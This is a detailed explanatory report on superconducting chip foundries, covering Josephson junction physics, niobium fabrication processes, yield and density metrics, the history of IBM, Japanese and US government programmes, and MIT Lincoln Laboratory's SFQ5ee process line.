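# Superconducting Electronics Foundries: Who Runs Them and Whether They Could Become a Control Point for AI Hardware

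## What a superconducting chip foundry makes and how it is judged

Superconducting electronics replaces semiconductors with metals that lose all electrical resistance at low temperature. The metal is nearly always niobium, which becomes superconducting at about 9 kelvin (−264 °C), and the chips work at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. They use Josephson junctions instead of transistors and can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz on very little energy. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) lists the uses so far as small microprocessors, digital radio receivers, readout for single-photon detectors, and control circuits for quantum computers. Snowcap Compute, a start-up spun out of the Belgian research centre imec, is working on AI processors.

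A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other people's designs, and few foundries can make superconducting chips. Mustafa and Köse name five established junction processes, those of MIT Lincoln Laboratory (a US defence research centre near Boston), the company SEEQC in New York State, Japan's national institute AIST, the Shanghai institute SIMIT and the European FLUXONICS foundry. Refrigeration is costly, but Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram (2026) write in *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* that the field's main obstacle is fabrication, which lags far behind that of silicon and has few modern facilities.

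### The junction, the pulse and the bit

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a barrier thin enough for current to tunnel through. In a niobium junction, the barrier is a film of aluminium oxide about one nanometre thick. Current crosses without any voltage up to a threshold called the critical current. Above it, the quantum phase difference between the two sides slips by one full turn, and a voltage pulse appears across the junction during the slip. The pulse's height and length vary a little, but its area, voltage multiplied by time, is always 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ weber. This amount, called the flux quantum, equals Planck's constant divided by twice the electron's charge. A typical pulse is about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds long.

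Flux also comes in whole quanta inside a closed superconducting loop, which allows the loop to serve as memory. *Passive memories beyond the Ising model* (2026) describes the simplest version, a loop with one junction. The loop holds one flux quantum when current circulates one way and zero when it circulates the other way, and either state persists without power. To write, the circuit sends in a pulse that pushes the junction past its critical current, and one quantum enters or leaves. The loop can store data only if its inductance multiplied by the junction's critical current exceeds the flux quantum, a condition that also affects the size of the chip.

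Single flux quantum (SFQ) logic computes with these pulses. A pulse that arrives within a clock period is a 1, and a period without a pulse is a 0. The pulses last only a few picoseconds and two will almost never reach a gate together, so each gate has to hold what has arrived, as *Duplication-Aware Retiming and Cell Interface Redesign for Superconductor Circuit Minimization* (2026) explains. In the classic form of the logic, a clock pulse then releases the result. The scheme is fast but needs many parts. According to *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), almost every gate needs its own clock line, shorter paths need extra storage cells so that bits arrive in step, and an output can drive only one input unless the designer adds a splitter. Tolpygo (2016), in *Superconductor Digital Electronics*, counts 12 junctions in an OR gate and 11 in an AND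 gate.

The energy of one switching event is roughly the critical current multiplied by the flux quantum. For a junction of 0.1 milliampere:

0.1 mA × 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ Wb ≈ 2×10⁻¹⁹ J

Tolpygo's fuller estimate is similar. Junctions in the published cells have an average critical current of 0.175 mA, and designers bias them at about 0.7 of that, so each switch uses 2.5×10⁻¹⁹ J. A logic operation takes about ten switches. Smaller currents would save energy, but thermal noise would flip more bits. Cooling to about 4 K offsets much of the advantage, since on Tolpygo's figures a refrigerator draws between 352 and 3,520 watts for every watt it removes from the chip.

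The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) uses the same junctions but loses less energy. Its basic cell has two loops side by side and represents a bit by the direction of a current. An alternating current supplies both the power and the clock. As this current rises, the cell's energy landscape changes from one valley to two, and a small input current determines which loop takes the flux. Because the landscape changes slowly, the state follows it without a sudden drop, and little energy turns to heat. Tolpygo cites a measured loss, at 5 GHz, of about a tenth of the critical current times the flux quantum. For the 50-microampere junctions common in such circuits, that is about 10⁻²⁰ J, the figure that *RIVERPlace* (2026) gives for a gate. AQFP circuits are slower, however, and take up more space. Tolpygo puts the limit for efficient operation at about 7 GHz, compared with some 70 GHz for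 the fastest SFQ logic from the same production line, and every AQFP cell contains bulky transformers.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

Tolpygo describes the full sequence for SFQ5ee, the Lincoln Laboratory process with eight niobium wiring layers. Making the junction begins with the niobium trilayer. In a vacuum chamber, argon ions knock atoms off a niobium target and the atoms settle on the wafer, a method called sputtering. The first layer is 150 nanometres of niobium and the second is 8 nanometres of aluminium. The operators then admit a little oxygen, which turns the aluminium's surface into the barrier, and sputter a second niobium film on top. The oxygen pressure and exposure time set the barrier's thickness. Current through the barrier falls exponentially as it thickens, with a characteristic length of only about 0.1 nanometre according to SCE Futures' teaching notes, *Lecture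 8*, so the oxidation largely determines whether a wafer is good.

Next, the foundry defines the junctions. It shines light through a mask to print small discs in a protective resist, then uses a plasma to etch away the upper niobium not covered by the discs, stopping at the aluminium oxide. Each remaining pillar is a junction, but the edge of its barrier is exposed. The foundry seals the exposed metal by anodization, which uses an electric current in a bath to grow about 50 nanometres of oxide over it. A second round of printing and etching cuts the lower niobium into wires.

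A junction in this state would be useless for SFQ logic, which needs it to recover after a single pulse. Once switched, it would stay resistive until the current fell far below the critical value. A shunt resistor, a strip of molybdenum connected across the junction, prevents this by damping it. To add the resistors, the line buries the junctions in silicon dioxide, polishes down to their tops, deposits and patterns the molybdenum, insulates it and opens contact holes.

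The foundry builds the wiring by repeating the same sequence for each layer. It sputters about 200 nanometres of niobium onto the wafer, etches the film into wires and covers them with an insulator about two and a half times as thick. A polishing machine then grinds the insulator flat, a step called planarization. Operators measure the remaining thickness at 49 points on the wafer and add more insulator if it is too thin. They then etch holes down to the wires, and the next niobium film fills the holes to form vertical connections called vias. The full process takes more than 400 steps and uses ordinary silicon-industry machines, including an Applied Materials sputtering system and a Canon lithography tool.

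Flatness matters because five of the niobium layers lie under the junctions, whose barriers are only one nanometre thick. *Advanced Fabrication Processes for Superconducting Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits* (Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues, 2015) reports a test that compared hundreds of junctions per wafer over awkward patterns of buried wire with others over flat ground. Across thirty wafers, the average conductance of the two groups differed by only 0.5 to 2 per cent. The worst bump left after polishing was 35 nanometres high and could have changed the conductance of a one-micrometre junction by about 4 per cent.

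Above about 200 °C, the standard junction's oxide barrier degrades and niobium readily takes up oxygen and hydrogen, which spoil it as a superconductor. Ordinary silicon factories process their wiring layers at around 400 °C, so they can't make these junctions. A niobium line has to deposit its insulator at a lower temperature, 150 °C in the Lincoln process, and silicon dioxide deposited at that temperature sticks where it lands instead of flowing into corners. Tolpygo, Mallek and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Toward Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Process With Planarized NbN and NbN/Nb Layers*, found that gaps between wires narrower than about 250 nanometres close over with a void inside, and that niobium fails to fill the smallest via holes for the same reason. The heat limit therefore also limits how densely the chip can be packed. For this reason, imec has turned to niobium titanium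 nitride, a compound that withstands 420 °C according to *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024).

### The measures of a process

A process node is a foundry's fixed set of layers, minimum sizes and design rules, which outsiders can use to design circuits for it. *Development of 15kA/cm2 Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) specifies SIMIT's Nb04 node in the usual form, with seven niobium layers, one molybdenum resistor layer, 19 masks and a target critical current density of 15 kA/cm².

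The number of niobium layers limits how much wiring, shielding and clock distribution can fit above and below the junctions. A well-shielded inductor alone uses three layers, one for the wire and two for the ground planes above and below it. The smallest wire width and the smallest junction size are separate figures, which can confuse readers used to silicon, where a node's name refers nominally to the transistor. A superconducting process "at 150 nanometres" has wires of that width, but its junctions may be 500 or 700 nanometres across.

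Critical current density is the largest current per unit of junction area that flows without resistance, and engineers have traditionally named processes after it. Typical values run from 10 to 100 microamperes per square micrometre (1 to 10 kA/cm²). Switching speed rises with the square root of the density, so a tenfold increase makes junctions about 3.2 times as fast. A higher density also makes junctions smaller, because the circuit designer fixes the current each one needs. The average density is of little use without a measure of how much it varies. *Fabrication and Properties of NbN/NbNx/NbN and Nb/NbNx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (Tolpygo, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critical current density of standard niobium junctions varies across a wafer by less than 10 per cent from lowest to highest. Large SFQ circuits often work only if their supply current stays within 10 per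 cent of its intended value.

Wafer size determines how many chips a line can make in one pass and which generation of tools it can use. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre wafer and about fifteen times the area of the 3-inch wafers AIST used in 2016.

Yield depends on defect density, the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. In the simplest model, the share of good chips is e⁻ᴰᴬ, where D is the defect density and A is the chip's area. At one flaw per two square centimetres, 61 per cent of 1 cm² chips would work but only 14 per cent of 4 cm² chips. Junctions that fall outside their limits also reduce yield. For a circuit of a million junctions to have an even chance of working, each junction's chance of falling outside its limits must be below about seven in ten million. Tolpygo reports from experience that real yields are worse than such formulas predict,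 because outliers are more common than a bell curve implies.

Foundries monitor all this with test chips on the same wafers. Tolpygo and Bolkhovsky's team used a set with about 3,600 test structures, most of which an automatic prober could measure at room temperature. A junction's conductance at room temperature predicts its critical current when cold, so a foundry can get most of the data it needs without cooling the chips.

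The last measure is junction density, the number of junctions per square centimetre. It is essential to distinguish demonstrated densities from targets. Lincoln Laboratory's working circuits had reached 1.3 million by 2016 and about 15 million by 2023. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm2* (2023) gives a design target of 400 million for a proposed set of materials, whose junctions were still under development when the paper appeared.

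### Why the chips stay sparse

Smaller junctions alone would not close the gap between those numbers, because the wire in each storage loop also takes up space. Under the storage condition above, a loop with a 0.1 mA junction needs an inductance of at least 21 picohenries. A narrow niobium wire in the Lincoln process supplies about 0.6 picohenry per micrometre, so the loop needs about 35 micrometres of wire for a junction little more than one micrometre across. Halving the critical current to save energy would double the inductance required.

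In the densest circuit that Tolpygo and Mallek's team had made by 2023, the inductors and the power transformer took up about 70 per cent of each cell, while junctions occupied about 11 per cent and vias 13 per cent. Moving the wires closer together lets their magnetic fields interfere. The circuit was a favourable case because it was a shift register, which repeats one small storage cell thousands of times, and its junctions needed no shunt resistors. Tolpygo had earlier estimated a realistic ceiling of 2 to 4 million junctions per square centimetre for circuits with shunts. His group's solution for the wires is niobium nitride, which provides roughly ten times the inductance or more in the same length. It is less clear whether the shunts can be removed. In 2023 the group considered niobium junctions self-damped enough to work without shunts at a current density of 600 microamperes per square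 micrometre, but in December 2025 it described them as still needing shunts at that density. It was also testing other barriers, whose critical current varied by about a third from the centre of the wafer to its edge.

Silicon is about a thousand times denser, and Tolpygo and Mallek's team think it highly unlikely that superconducting circuits will ever catch up, because a loop of current needs more room than a packet of charge. Superconducting circuits also contain far fewer devices than modern silicon chips. *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* (2026), by Holmes, who leads the industry roadmap for the field, lists the largest circuit demonstrated in each logic family. The record is about 810,000 junctions, in an SFQ circuit that runs on alternating current, which is between the transistor counts of Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its 80486 of 1989. The largest AQFP circuit has about 21,000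 junctions, and the largest in the classic, direct-current form of SFQ has about 25,000.

The foundries are only partly responsible for this. Classic SFQ logic supplies current to every junction in parallel, and Razmkhah and colleagues cite a 32-bit multiplier in the Lincoln process that would fill 550 mm² and draw about 85 amperes. According to Tolpygo, the most current anyone had successfully fed into such a circuit by 2016 was about 3 amperes. Powering the logic differently removes that limit, but improving the production line does not.

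### Four kinds of line

Whether an outsider can get a chip made depends on the kind of production line as well as its recipe. A laboratory cleanroom at a university or institute serves that institution's own scientists. It may draw junctions with an electron beam, which resolves details below 20 nanometres but writes them one at a time, and it can change the recipe between batches. This suits experiments on a few devices, but not making a circuit of 100,000 junctions that someone else has designed.

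A research foundry offers a fixed process node and makes small batches of outside users' designs, often putting several on one multi-project wafer run so that the users share the cost. Lincoln Laboratory and AIST work this way. A merchant foundry, such as SEEQC's, sells the same service commercially, in principle to anyone who can pay and is legally allowed to buy. A company's own fab makes only its owner's designs, and the owner can keep the process secret.

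A company can own a chipmaking process without owning the plant that runs it. D-Wave Systems, the Canadian maker of quantum annealing computers, developed a six-layer niobium process and ran it in a Cypress Semiconductor plant in Bloomington, Minnesota. Tolpygo ranked it among the three most advanced processes in the world in 2016, when no description of it had been published. Holmes notes that IBM now has its quantum chips made at a 300-millimetre foundry in Albany, New York. In such cases neither company can make the chips alone, so either can stop production, the plant owner by shutting down the machines and the process owner by withholding the instructions.

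### Digital circuits and qubits

Most of the commercial demand for superconducting chips comes from quantum computing. Qubits also use Josephson junctions, but they have to lose as little energy as possible, whereas an SFQ junction has to shed its energy through a shunt resistor every time it switches. SCE Futures notes that qubit makers therefore evaporate aluminium for their junctions and favour clean substrates such as sapphire, while digital lines use niobium on silicon. The deposited insulators that a logic chip needs for its wiring absorb microwave energy that a qubit has to keep.

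The critical currents differ even more. *Passive memories beyond the Ising model* puts the junction energy of an SFQ storage loop about a thousand times above that of a superconducting qubit, which corresponds to critical currents of roughly 60 microamperes for the loop and 60 nanoamperes for the qubit. The smallest junction that the SFQ5ee process can resolve, about 250 nanometres across, has a critical current of 5 microamperes, some eighty times too high for a qubit. To make qubits, such a line would have to grow a different barrier and probably change its materials. For a qubit line to make digital logic, it would need many planarized niobium layers, shunt resistors, and hundreds of thousands of uniform junctions. A plant that makes excellent qubits may therefore be unable to supply digital chips.

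Skills and tools carry over between qubit and digital fabrication. *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron...* (2014) records that Lincoln Laboratory's digital junctions grew out of a decade of work on niobium trilayers for qubits. The SFQ circuits that sit beside qubits to control and read them fall between ordinary digital circuits and qubits. They must give off almost no heat, so designers choose a low critical current density. Mustafa and Köse cite an output circuit made in AIST's process, at 2.5 microamperes per square micrometre, that dissipates 74 nanowatts. A comparable circuit in Lincoln Laboratory's process, at 100 microamperes per square micrometre, uses about a hundred times as much power.

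## How company programmes ended and a few lines survived, 1969 to 2012

Around 1980, several large electronics companies were developing superconducting chips, hoping to build faster computers. Most of this work had ended by 1990 because silicon chips kept improving and needed no refrigeration. The remaining production lines were small. No one found a product that needed superconducting chips in large numbers, so governments provided most of the funding.

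### IBM's Josephson computer

IBM had already tried one superconducting switch, the cryotron, in which the magnetic field of one wire destroys the superconductivity of another. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) recounts that the company gave it up in 1965, when its thin-film technology was still too immature to yield working circuits. By then the IBM physicist Juri Matisoo had started working on Josephson junctions, using evaporators left over from the cryotron work. In 1966 he reported a junction that switched in less than a nanosecond, and IBM formed a research programme around such switches.

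The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes. In late 1972 it agreed to pay about a quarter of the programme's costs, according to the historian Mody's *Between research and development* (2016). At its peak in the early 1980s, the programme employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *From 'superinventor' to superconductor* (1987) puts the total at some $300 million over 14 years, which would put the start in 1969. Mody's total of roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars is more plausible, because the Monitor's figures average more than $21 million a year, above Mody's figure for the peak.

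IBM made most of its junctions from lead alloys. To control the barrier, its engineers grew oxide on the first metal film while a plasma removed some of it, until the two processes balanced and the thickness stopped changing. Physics Today reported in 1978 that cooling and rewarming lead puts it under stress and makes it sprout needle-like growths. IBM and Bell Laboratories added small amounts of indium and gold to strengthen it. Hayakawa wrote in *Josephson computer technology* (1986) that even the improved junctions could change while stored at room temperature, as other metals diffused into the lead, and that many failed from the start.

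The circuits used latching logic, in which a junction that switches stays at a voltage until its supply current drops to nearly zero. An alternating supply reset the whole chip at the end of every cycle. But if the current reversed too quickly, some junctions passed straight into the opposite voltage state without resetting, a fault called punchthrough. Gallagher and colleagues, two of whom wrote the history's account of this project, doubted that a practical cycle could be much shorter than one nanosecond. SFQ logic avoids the problem because its junctions reset themselves, but it came too late for IBM.

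The most complex superconducting system IBM completed was a test version of the slowest signal path in a planned small computer. The path ran through three chips and about ten levels of logic, and worked with a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds. The computer's cache, the fast memory beside the processor, was not ready, so the engineers substituted a wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond.

In 1981 IBM also began setting up a development line at its plant in East Fishkill, New York. The line formed each junction on the edge of a niobium film and used a lead alloy only for the second electrode. By mid-1983 it had met most of its targets. Critical currents varied by 10 to 15 per cent either way on chips with 1,000 to 2,000 logic switches, each containing several junctions.

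### Why IBM stopped

IBM's management had nearly ended the programme before the line existed. In 1980 an internal study led by the physicist Emerson Pugh estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. At the end of that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme. Joseph Logue, one of the three dissenters, thought it was so badly managed that no one could tell whether the technology worked. He took it over and asked for two years to find out. The project veterans Mody interviewed mostly disputed Logue's view of the management, but they agreed that basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium, had stayed open for a long time.

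A second study under Pugh was less favourable, and IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. Gallagher and colleagues list silicon's progress first among the reasons. The expected speed advantage over silicon had fallen to about a factor of three at introduction and would probably shrink further. IBM also had no robust design for a 4-kilobit cache, and punchthrough limited the clock speed. Thermal noise kept designers from reducing critical currents much below 100 microamperes, so smaller circuits would have saved less power than they wanted.

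Accounts differ on how far manufacturing was to blame. Gallagher and colleagues maintain that fabrication, though very hard, was not the limiting factor. Hayakawa, who ran a rival project in Japan, thought that lead-alloy memories probably failed because their circuits needed tighter tolerances than the process could hold. The IBM history gives his view some support. It records that critical currents at East Fishkill still varied with the surrounding pattern, for reasons the engineers did not understand, and that this affected the dense layouts needed for cache. Better manufacturing might therefore have rescued the memory but would not have restored the lead over silicon.

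### The niobium trilayer

Niobium is hard and survives repeated cooling, but its natural oxide makes a poor barrier because it gives a flat junction so much capacitance that the junction switches slowly. In the early 1980s, two American laboratories replaced the oxide with other materials. Researchers at the computer company Sperry used silicon. They made a single junction the size of a whole wafer and then removed most of it, leaving small junctions where the circuit needed them. At Bell Laboratories, Michael Gurvitch and colleagues used a thin film of oxidized aluminium, which produced the niobium trilayer that foundries still use.

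The niobium trilayer solved the durability problem and changed how engineers made chips. Niobium suited the silicon industry's dry etching methods and tolerated more heat during processing than lead-alloy junctions, which had to stay below 100 °C.

A contact hole still had to fit entirely on top of the junction, which limited how small the junction could be. In the late 1980s a small IBM group solved this with planarization, which exposed the junctions' tops so that a wire could run across them. IBM had already given up the computer, but the group helped to develop the modern process. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the work through a consortium, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied the trilayers.

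### Japan's national programme

From 1981 to 1989, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran a project to build a supercomputer capable of ten billion calculations a second, about 20 times faster than existing ones. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Oki and Toshiba took part. According to Electronic Design's *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops*, MITI backed Josephson junctions alongside two kinds of fast semiconductor chip, so the project did not depend on superconductors. Fransman (2009), in *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, explains that MITI stepped in because companies were investing too little in such uncertain technologies, and that competition with IBM also influenced its decision.

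Japanese laboratories kept going after IBM stopped, and they had the niobium junctions that IBM had lacked. NEC demonstrated a 1-kilobit memory in 1987. A year later Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit memory and a 4-bit microprocessor with a 1.1 GHz clock. The government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, where Hayakawa worked, later built a complete small computer. *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1* describes its four chips, which had more than 22,000 junctions in total, ran a full set of 27 basic instructions and dissipated 6.2 milliwatts, not counting refrigeration.

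These machines showed that niobium circuits of a few thousand junctions could work reliably enough to compute, but they did not establish a commercial case for superconducting computers. By the time of the Fujitsu memory, IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon cache chip that responded in less than a nanosecond at room temperature. Mody writes that the Japanese effort ended with the same conclusion as IBM's, that silicon had advanced too fast for superconducting computers to catch up.

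### Hypres, TRW and ISTEC

Sadeg Faris, an IBM researcher, had argued that the company should begin with small products instead of a mainframe. When IBM closed the project in 1983, he left with licences to its patents and founded Hypres in Elmsford, New York. Hypres first sold an oscilloscope for very fast signals, then voltage standards, chips that use the Josephson effect to produce an exactly known voltage. The market for these chips was tiny. In 1991 the US standards institute NIST was supplying about 20 a year, and all of the world's roughly 30 major standards laboratories already had NIST's designs.

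Hypres also made chips for outsiders, on 150-millimetre wafers that could carry many different designs. The National Security Agency's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) dates this service to 1983, but a timeline in Radparvar's company slides, *Digital SQUID Magnetometers for Read-out of Detectors and Magnetic Particles* (2015), lists it only in a phase that began in 1989. In 2005 Hypres's main business was radio equipment for the US Defense Department. In 2015 it had 33 employees and projects for the departments of defence and energy, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, and it still described itself as the only commercial foundry in the field.

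The American aerospace company TRW had a more advanced line, which belonged to Northrop Grumman by 2003. The line doubled its critical current density about every two years, from 2 kA/cm² in 1998 to 8 kA/cm² in 2002, and was moving to 20 kA/cm² when it closed. It made FLUX-1, an experimental 8-bit microprocessor with about 63,000 junctions on one square centimetre. Northrop Grumman shut the foundry in mid-2004, although the NSA's panel considered its process the best in the world at the time. The panel's survey of foundries records the closure but gives no reason. The company kept some of its experts and a research group in Baltimore.

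In Japan, the work moved to the Superconductivity Research Laboratory of ISTEC, a centre run jointly by government and industry. Its foundry served research groups across the country, with a standard process at 2.5 kA/cm² and a denser one in development. Hidaka, Nagasawa and colleagues (2008) report in *Improvements in Fabrication Process for Nb-Based Single Flux Quantum Circuits in Japan* that a government project from September 2002 to March 2007 paid for an overhaul of every step of the standard process. Only half of the wafers were usable before the overhaul, and the share rose sharply afterwards.

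### What the NSA's panel found in 2005

The NSA commissioned its assessment to find out whether SFQ logic could replace silicon in a petaflops computer, which performs a million billion calculations a second. Fernand Bedard, Nancy Welker and John Pinkston, the officials who had followed IBM's work for the agency in the 1970s, signed the assessment, and Pinkston chaired the panel.

The panel listed ten institutions that made niobium logic chips or did related research. Most were laboratories that used two layers of wiring, and none used more than three. The table compares five of the ten.

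| Line | Critical current density (kA/cm²) | Smallest junction (µm²) | Wiring layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Northrop Grumman (closed 2004) | 8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Hypres, densest process | 4.5 and 6.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| ISTEC | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2 |
| AIST | 1.6 | 7.8 | 2 |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 0.5 and 10 | 0.5 | 2 |

The panel concluded that there were "no true production lines" for superconducting chips anywhere in the world. It wanted a frozen process with planarized layers, more wiring and a junction density of 1 to 3 million per square centimetre by 2010, up from at most 100,000 at the time. Clean superconducting foundries had one or two defects per square centimetre, and the panel thought large chips would need about 0.1. It also wanted equipment that could test whole wafers at 4 K. None of this required new kinds of machine, since silicon factories had used suitable tools in the 1990s.

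Production volume was a separate problem. An earlier petaflops design called for about 37,000 superconducting chips containing 100 billion junctions in total. If one chip in five worked, a foundry would have had to start 240 wafers a month for two years. Northrop Grumman's line had been starting about 300 wafers a year, each a quarter of the area of the wafers in that estimate.

The panel proposed spending between $372 million and $437 million over five years on the whole technology. About $125 million would go to chip manufacture: $60 million for a pilot line, $45 million for a production line and $20 million for testing, packaging and other support. To save money, the panel preferred a single site run by a contractor and owned wholly or partly by the government. Outside customers could pay to use spare capacity, which would offset some of the cost. The panel saw no commercial demand large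 enough to attract private investment and expected the federal government to be the main user.

It also predicted that without new money, research would continue in universities and foreign laboratories, with modest gains and little continuity. The outcome was between this forecast and the proposal. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reached the density target, but years late and in a research foundry. Some of the later federal money came from a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

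Hypres improved its process on a smaller scale. In 2013 it offered customers six planarized layers, up from four (Cold Facts, *HYPRES announces commercial availability of new chip fabrication process*, 2013). SEEQC later separated from Hypres and now runs the foundry. In Japan, the national institute AIST opened a cleanroom for superconducting circuits in 2012. By 2014, all four engineers who had described the overhaul of the Japanese process in 2008 were working at AIST. That year, *Niobium 9-Layer Fabrication Process for Superconducting Large-Scale SFQ Circuits* (Nagasawa, Hinode and colleagues, 2014) presented the successor to that process.

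## MIT Lincoln Laboratory's niobium line, 2013 to 2026

When the NSA's panel surveyed the field in 2005, Lincoln Laboratory already made very small junctions but had only two layers of wiring, which grew to eight by 2014. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the added layers because it wanted a superconducting computer and could find no company able to make the chips.

### The C3 programme

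IARPA invited proposals for its Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) programme in July 2013 because it feared that the power and cooling needs of large computers were becoming unmanageable. On the programme's web page, *Cryogenic Computing Complexity*, IARPA projected that a superconducting machine could reach one petaflops on about 25 kilowatts, including refrigeration, and 100 petaflops on about 200 kilowatts.

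*Cryogenic Computing Complexity Program* (Manheimer, 2015) set out a five-year plan in two phases. Contractors would spend three years developing the parts separately, then combine them in a working prototype. In December 2014 IARPA announced contracts with teams led by IBM, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN (Nextgov, *IARPA awards contracts for supercomputer development*, 2014). IBM worked on memory, Raytheon BBN on logic, and Northrop Grumman on both, according to *Beyond CMOS* (Military & Aerospace Electronics).

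The planned prototype was small but well beyond anything that existed. *Fabrication Challenges for Superconductor Electronics* (Holmes, 2019) lists one 64-bit processor, two accelerators for parallel work, a 10 GHz clock and about 268 megabytes of main memory. Holmes, then a programme manager at DARPA, wrote that no commercial foundry could make circuits of the required complexity, so IARPA was paying to upgrade the one at Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratory would then "transfer the technology elsewhere as directed". Holmes did not say who would direct the transfer, but the wording implies that the government, as sponsor, could order a second plant to adopt the process.

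Northrop Grumman, which had shut its own foundry in 2004, took part in C3 as a designer. Lincoln Laboratory mounted nine of the company's chips on a superconducting carrier, which connects them without electrical resistance. Holmes's 2019 slides cover this module and several test chips, but no complete computer.

### From SFQ3ee to SFQ5ee

The laboratory released its improvements as a series of process nodes. The "ee" in the node names stands for "energy efficient", because the engineers tuned the recipes for the low-power logic that C3 needed. The table follows the October 2017 roadmap, which Holmes reproduced. A slightly different version appears in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Superconducting Integrated Circuits* (2020). The dates show when the laboratory planned to give design teams early access.

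| Node | Early access | Niobium layers | Critical current density (µA/µm²) | Smallest junction (nm) | Narrowest wire (nm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFQ3ee | 2013 | 4 | 100 | 700 | 500 |
| SFQ4ee | 2014 | 8 | 100 | 700 | 500 |
| SFQ5ee | 2015 | 8 | 100 | 700 | 350 |
| SFQ6ee | 2016 | 9 | 100 | 700 | 350 |
| SFQ5hs | 2017 | 8 | 200 | 700 | 350 |
| SFQ7ee | 2018 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 250 |

The largest step was from SFQ3ee to SFQ4ee, which doubled the niobium layers to eight and planarized all of them. SFQ5ee kept the eight layers and narrowed the wires. Tolpygo and colleagues also added a thin molybdenum nitride film for compact inductors, and very small resistances that let unwanted flux leak out of storage loops.

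SFQ5ee became the laboratory's standard node. It uses 200-millimetre wafers and has eight planarized niobium layers, junctions at least 700 nanometres across and a critical current density of 100 µA/µm². The laboratory has continued to refine it, and *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the narrowest wires are now 250 nanometres wide and that users can also choose critical current densities of 2, 4, 200 or 600 µA/µm².

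Progress beyond SFQ5ee has been much slower than the roadmap planned. Holmes's copy of the roadmap is marked "Stopped here!", and SFQ7ee, due in 2018, was still in development at the end of 2025. In the meantime, Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues stacked one layer of junctions above another (*Planarized Fabrication Process With Two Layers of SIS Josephson Junctions*, 2019), and other experimental versions got wires down to 150 nanometres. None of these experimental recipes has replaced SFQ5ee for outside designs.

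### The test chips with 810,000 junctions

The line's best-known product is a shift register, a chain of cells that each hold one bit and pass it to the next cell on every clock cycle. In *AC-Biased Shift Registers as Fabrication Process Benchmark Circuits*, Semenov, Polyakov and Tolpygo (2017) tested one with 202,280 cells and about 809,000 junctions, four per cell, on a chip one centimetre square. They designed it to measure the quality of the fabrication process. By changing the strength of individual clock pulses, they could measure how much variation each cell tolerated and infer the critical currents of its junctions.

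The critical currents varied by about 3 microamperes (one standard deviation) around a target of 125. The spread was the same in a register with one-twelfth as many cells, so the junctions were no less uniform in the larger circuit. Only four measurements pointed to likely manufacturing faults, a rate of about five per million junctions. *Characterization of Flux Trapping in and Fabrication of Large-Scale Superconductor Circuits* (Golden, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of smaller registers, found about one defect per million among more than three million junctions.

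A processor with the same number of junctions would be much harder to make than the shift register. The register repeats one small cell, so the designers had to perfect only that cell and the versions that turn corners or read out data. Each cell sends its bit to a single neighbour a few micrometres away. A processor needs many kinds of gate, connected by wires of different lengths, and pulses that take different routes must reach each gate in the right clock period. The register also avoids the need to supply large currents, because an alternating current powers its cells through transformers.

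A shift register also tolerates faults that would ruin a computation. Semenov and colleagues tested six large chips, of which one was fully operational and the other five worked in part. Even in the best measurements, 62 cells passed their bits through without waiting for the clock, so the data came out intact but 62 clock periods early. In a processor, a bit that arrived one period early would usually give a wrong result, and Semenov and colleagues acknowledged that the effect would be unacceptable in a practical circuit. Holmes's description of the chip as having 810,000 junctions "all working" is therefore generous. The chip is strong evidence that the line can make nearly a million uniform junctions together, though only weak evidence that anyone could use them for a processor.

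### Yield

Johnson puts the density of killer defects, those that stop a circuit from working, at about 0.3 per square centimetre on an average SFQ5ee wafer. The wiring contributes about 0.03 per layer. The simple yield formula, e⁻ᴰᴬ, then gives:

5 mm square chip (0.25 cm²): e^(−0.3 × 0.25) ≈ 93%

1 cm square chip (1 cm²): e^(−0.3 × 1) ≈ 74%

Large die (8 cm²): e^(−0.3 × 8) ≈ 9%

The first result agrees with Johnson's statement that more than 90 per cent of chips are typically free of defects. The last result is for a die about as large as the biggest AI processors. A 200-millimetre wafer has an area of 314 cm², enough for at most 39 such dies, of which three or four would work.

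The line is considerably cleaner than the foundries that the NSA's panel surveyed in 2005. Reaching the panel's goal of 0.1 defects per square centimetre would raise the yield of the 8 cm² die to about 45 per cent.

These percentages are upper limits because they don't count failures from other causes. Holmes showed the junction resistances on two SFQ5ee wafers, labelling one "Good" and the other "Bad!", so results sometimes varied between batches. Golden and colleagues also found that some defects judged harmless in optical inspection caused cells to trap magnetic flux.

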